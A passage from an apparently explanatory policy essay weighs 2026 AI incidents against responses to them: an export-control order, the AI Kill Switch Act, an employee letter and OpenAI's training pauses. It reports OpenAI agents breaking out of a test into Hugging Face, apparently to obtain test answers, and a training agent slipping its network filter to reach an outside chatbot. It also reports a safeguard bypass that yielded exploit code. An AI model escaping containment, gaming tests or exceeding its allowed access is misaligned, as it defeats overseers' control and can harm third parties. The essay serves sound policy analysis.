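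The rule uses the probability of harm, which can change much less than a capability forecast. For example, the doubtful forecaster went from 30% to 90% on whether models can break into defended companies. Suppose they think serious harm has a 5% chance this year if models can do it, and no chance otherwise. Their probability of harm then rises from 1.5% to 4.5%, still below the 5% threshold.

People who agree about the danger can also disagree about L. If a measure would prevent only a fifth of the loss, L falls to 200 and the threshold rises to 25%.

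### Reversible steps and better evidence

Governments and companies can also pay to learn more before deciding. Suppose the probability of harm is 4%, and an investigation would show that it is really either 1% (an 85% chance) or 21% (a 15% chance). Without the investigation, the best choice is to wait, at an expected loss of 40. With it, they would wait in the first case and act in the second, for an expected loss of

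0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × 50 = 16

The investigation is therefore worth up to 24, if the harm doesn't happen first. If its possible results were 50% and 70%, it would be worth nothing for this decision, because both are far above the threshold.

A temporary measure can reduce the risk in the meantime. Because it prevents harm only while it is in force, its drawbacks have to be weighed against the risk during those weeks. It also has to be easy to undo, and a pause in training is usually easier to undo than a new law.

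Keeping records is often worthwhile because nobody knows in advance which ones an investigation will need. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company keeps customer data from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards, although this is a real drawback with customers. Without stored transcripts, Platformer and others might still believe that the Hugging Face agents mainly wanted the test answers. A rule written in July to keep such answers off the internet would not have addressed the agents' main aim.

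Audits and regular tests serve the same purpose. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposes that AI companies also run their pre-release tests on their best internal models, perhaps every quarter (Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*). She also suggests placing "resident examiners" inside AI companies, as financial regulators do at large banks.

### The export-control order on Anthropic's models

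The US government's most forceful intervention of the summer came a month before the Hugging Face break-in and concerned two versions of one Anthropic model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected security partners.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both versions |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national to use either one, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone |
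| 26 June | The department exempted selected partners from the rule on Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls on both |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access |

Anthropic says it shut out all users because it could not check their nationalities in real time. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order cited two legal grounds: a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

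The order gave Anthropic no details of the concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

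This was new evidence about defences. It was not evidence about propensity, because people had deliberately prompted the model, and it was only weak evidence about capability if older models could do the same. Under the threshold rule, withdrawing Fable 5 prevents almost no loss from this technique if attackers can switch to another model.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, though, and the government may have known more than it told the company. One narrow bypass is some evidence that broader ones exist. A full bypass of Fable 5 would have exposed Mythos 5's hacking ability. Mayer Brown thinks the public record gave the department a factual basis for its fear of foreign military use.

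The order's breadth is harder to defend, since it covered every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called this unprecedented and objected that one-off private directives leave the public uninformed about the threat. According to Mayer Brown, the department had previously advised that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

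According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the controls ended after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government reversed the order within 18 days, but the order still caused considerable disruption. Comparing Fable 5 with older models first might have avoided much of it.

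### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", meaning the break-in and the events behind the export-control order.

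But the text is time-stamped 13 July, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out was three days before the public first heard of the break-in. The break-in therefore drew attention to an existing proposal and provided an argument for it. The June order may have helped inspire the proposal, since the sponsors complain that the government had to use an export law "awkwardly" to shut down a model.

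The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that sell access to AI systems costing over $100 million in computing to develop, and that earn at least $500 million a year from them. They would have to:

- be able to stop a system, cut off its users or shut it down;
- report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days;
- after an emergency order, preserve the model and its activity records and let the government check that they had complied.

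Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. They must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

The Hugging Face break-in began in a structured test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the internet, but the text doesn't settle this. The bill also defines companies by the systems they offer to others, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. So the bill might not have covered the incident that its sponsors used to promote it.

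In July, OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not realise in time that it needed to, so a missing off switch was not the main problem. A second escape, on 20 September, is better evidence for the bill. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes how an agent in training found a gap in its network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired within about 12 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic stop failed. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

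Lawmakers also disagree about who should control the switch. Senator John Kennedy's rival bill would leave control with the companies, and Senator Rand Paul blocked that bill in September. Experts cited by Stan doubt that a switch is enough, because large models run across many data centres that one company may not fully control.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Some coverage presented the letter alongside the break-in. *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) cites the escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as a reason to support the letter.

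The letter doesn't mention any incident. It argues that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down now.

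The letter was thus mainly a response to a forecast of how fast AI capabilities would advance, and a break-in is poor evidence about that. Anthropic's endorsement cites its June research on self-improving AI, which also predates the break-in. The incident may still have persuaded some people to sign. One OpenAI signatory wrote that "recent events" had shown alignment needed more resources than people had thought.

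A single incident can change one policy view and leave another in place. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi describes supporting the preparation of tools for a slowdown before the break-in, but thinking it premature to force one. Afterwards, thezvi considered the preparation more urgent and thought that OpenAI in particular might need to halt to fix severe alignment problems. Singling out OpenAI was sensible, because the new evidence about propensity was strongest for its own models.

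The letter's request is easy to justify under the threshold rule. Developing ways to verify and coordinate a slowdown costs far less than a slowdown, so it is worthwhile even if the chance of needing one is fairly low. The tools would also take time to develop, so a government that waits for proof may not have them when it needs them. A critic could reply that a government with such tools is more likely to use them. If so, C should also include the cost of a mistaken slowdown.

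Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi quotes, objects that the letter's phrase "address emerging risks" lets readers imagine today's escaped agents while some signatories mean human extinction. This ambiguity probably helped attract signatures, but it makes the letter weak evidence of what its signatories believe.

### OpenAI's pauses in training

OpenAI's response followed the evidence more closely. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's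 largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer.

OpenAI gave two separate reasons for the pause. The first was the break-in, which was evidence about propensity and containment. The second was that internal tests had suggested its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, which was evidence about capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported this on 7 August. Someone who thought the break-in showed nothing new about hacking skill could still have supported the pause because of the Astra tests.

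OpenAI used the time to isolate its test environments and extend its monitoring, which it said would add about 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity. Staff now had to pause a run if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. In September they took two and a half hours to stop a run.

That failure was new evidence about containment, and OpenAI responded with a broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the pause lasted until 1 October and that a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Before resuming, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new containment. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet among the findings. Unlike a pause alone, tests like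 these could show whether the August repairs had been enough.

A company that pauses itself also decides when to restart. In August, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic had different models and different incidents, so both decisions could have been right, but outsiders had little way to check either. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any such training run. If an independent body reviewed those documents, the decision to restart would no longer depend on the company's word.

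### The debate over legislating after a shock

One side argues that governments should act while they can, because warnings are rare and attention fades. Lehane (2026) makes this case on behalf of OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, which calls for "meaningful action over policy perfection" and urges Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before adjourning. State lawmakers behind three AI safety laws also called the summer's events a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

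The argument for changing policy after a single incident is strongest where delay could cause serious harm. A break-in that does little damage serves as a warning, and the next one may do more. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, security experts predicted that open-weight models would be able to repeat the attack within months. Public attention can also overcome opposition that has nothing to do with the evidence. Lehane says OpenAI now supports some California bills it had previously declined to endorse.

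But Lehane doesn't show how quickly the window closes, and warnings were not rare in 2026. Lieu was already citing further hacks in August, and the second OpenAI escape followed in September. OpenAI also has an interest in helping to write the rules it will have to follow, although that doesn't make its proposals wrong.

The other side says rules made after a vivid event fit that event too closely. Toner gives a possible example from before July. As AI became better at helping human hackers, the White House began in effect to require safety tests before new models went on sale. Those tests didn't cover the danger from unreleased models inside companies, the source of the Hugging Face attack. Rules now focused on escaped test agents could miss the next danger in the same way.

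Policies made in response to a single incident could also draw attention from harms that are already common. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy research group IAPS, cites a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment. Only 15% installed security updates at least monthly, and nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise. An executive quoted by Axios expects criminals to spend the next few months using AI to make their existing attacks cheaper, rather than trying new techniques. A kill switch at OpenAI would not update a hospital's old software or stop an attacker running a downloaded model on their own computer.

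Lawmakers can address both dangers, but time and money spent on one may leave less for the other. IAPS recommends more funding for repairs and emergency response, along with a bureau of cyber statistics that could track whether AI is increasing the number of attacks. The statistics would be useful whichever side is right about the main danger.

The two arguments conflict less over duties to report incidents, keep logs and allow audits than over detailed technical rules. Those duties would have been useful whether the summer's big event had been an escaped agent, a criminal using an open model or a false alarm, so there is little reason to delay them until every investigation is finished. Specific limits on training or release depend much more on what the incident showed. If Congress wants to pass those quickly too, it can give them an expiry date. The Kill Switch Act has a weaker version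 of this, requiring the government to update the Act's main definitions every year.
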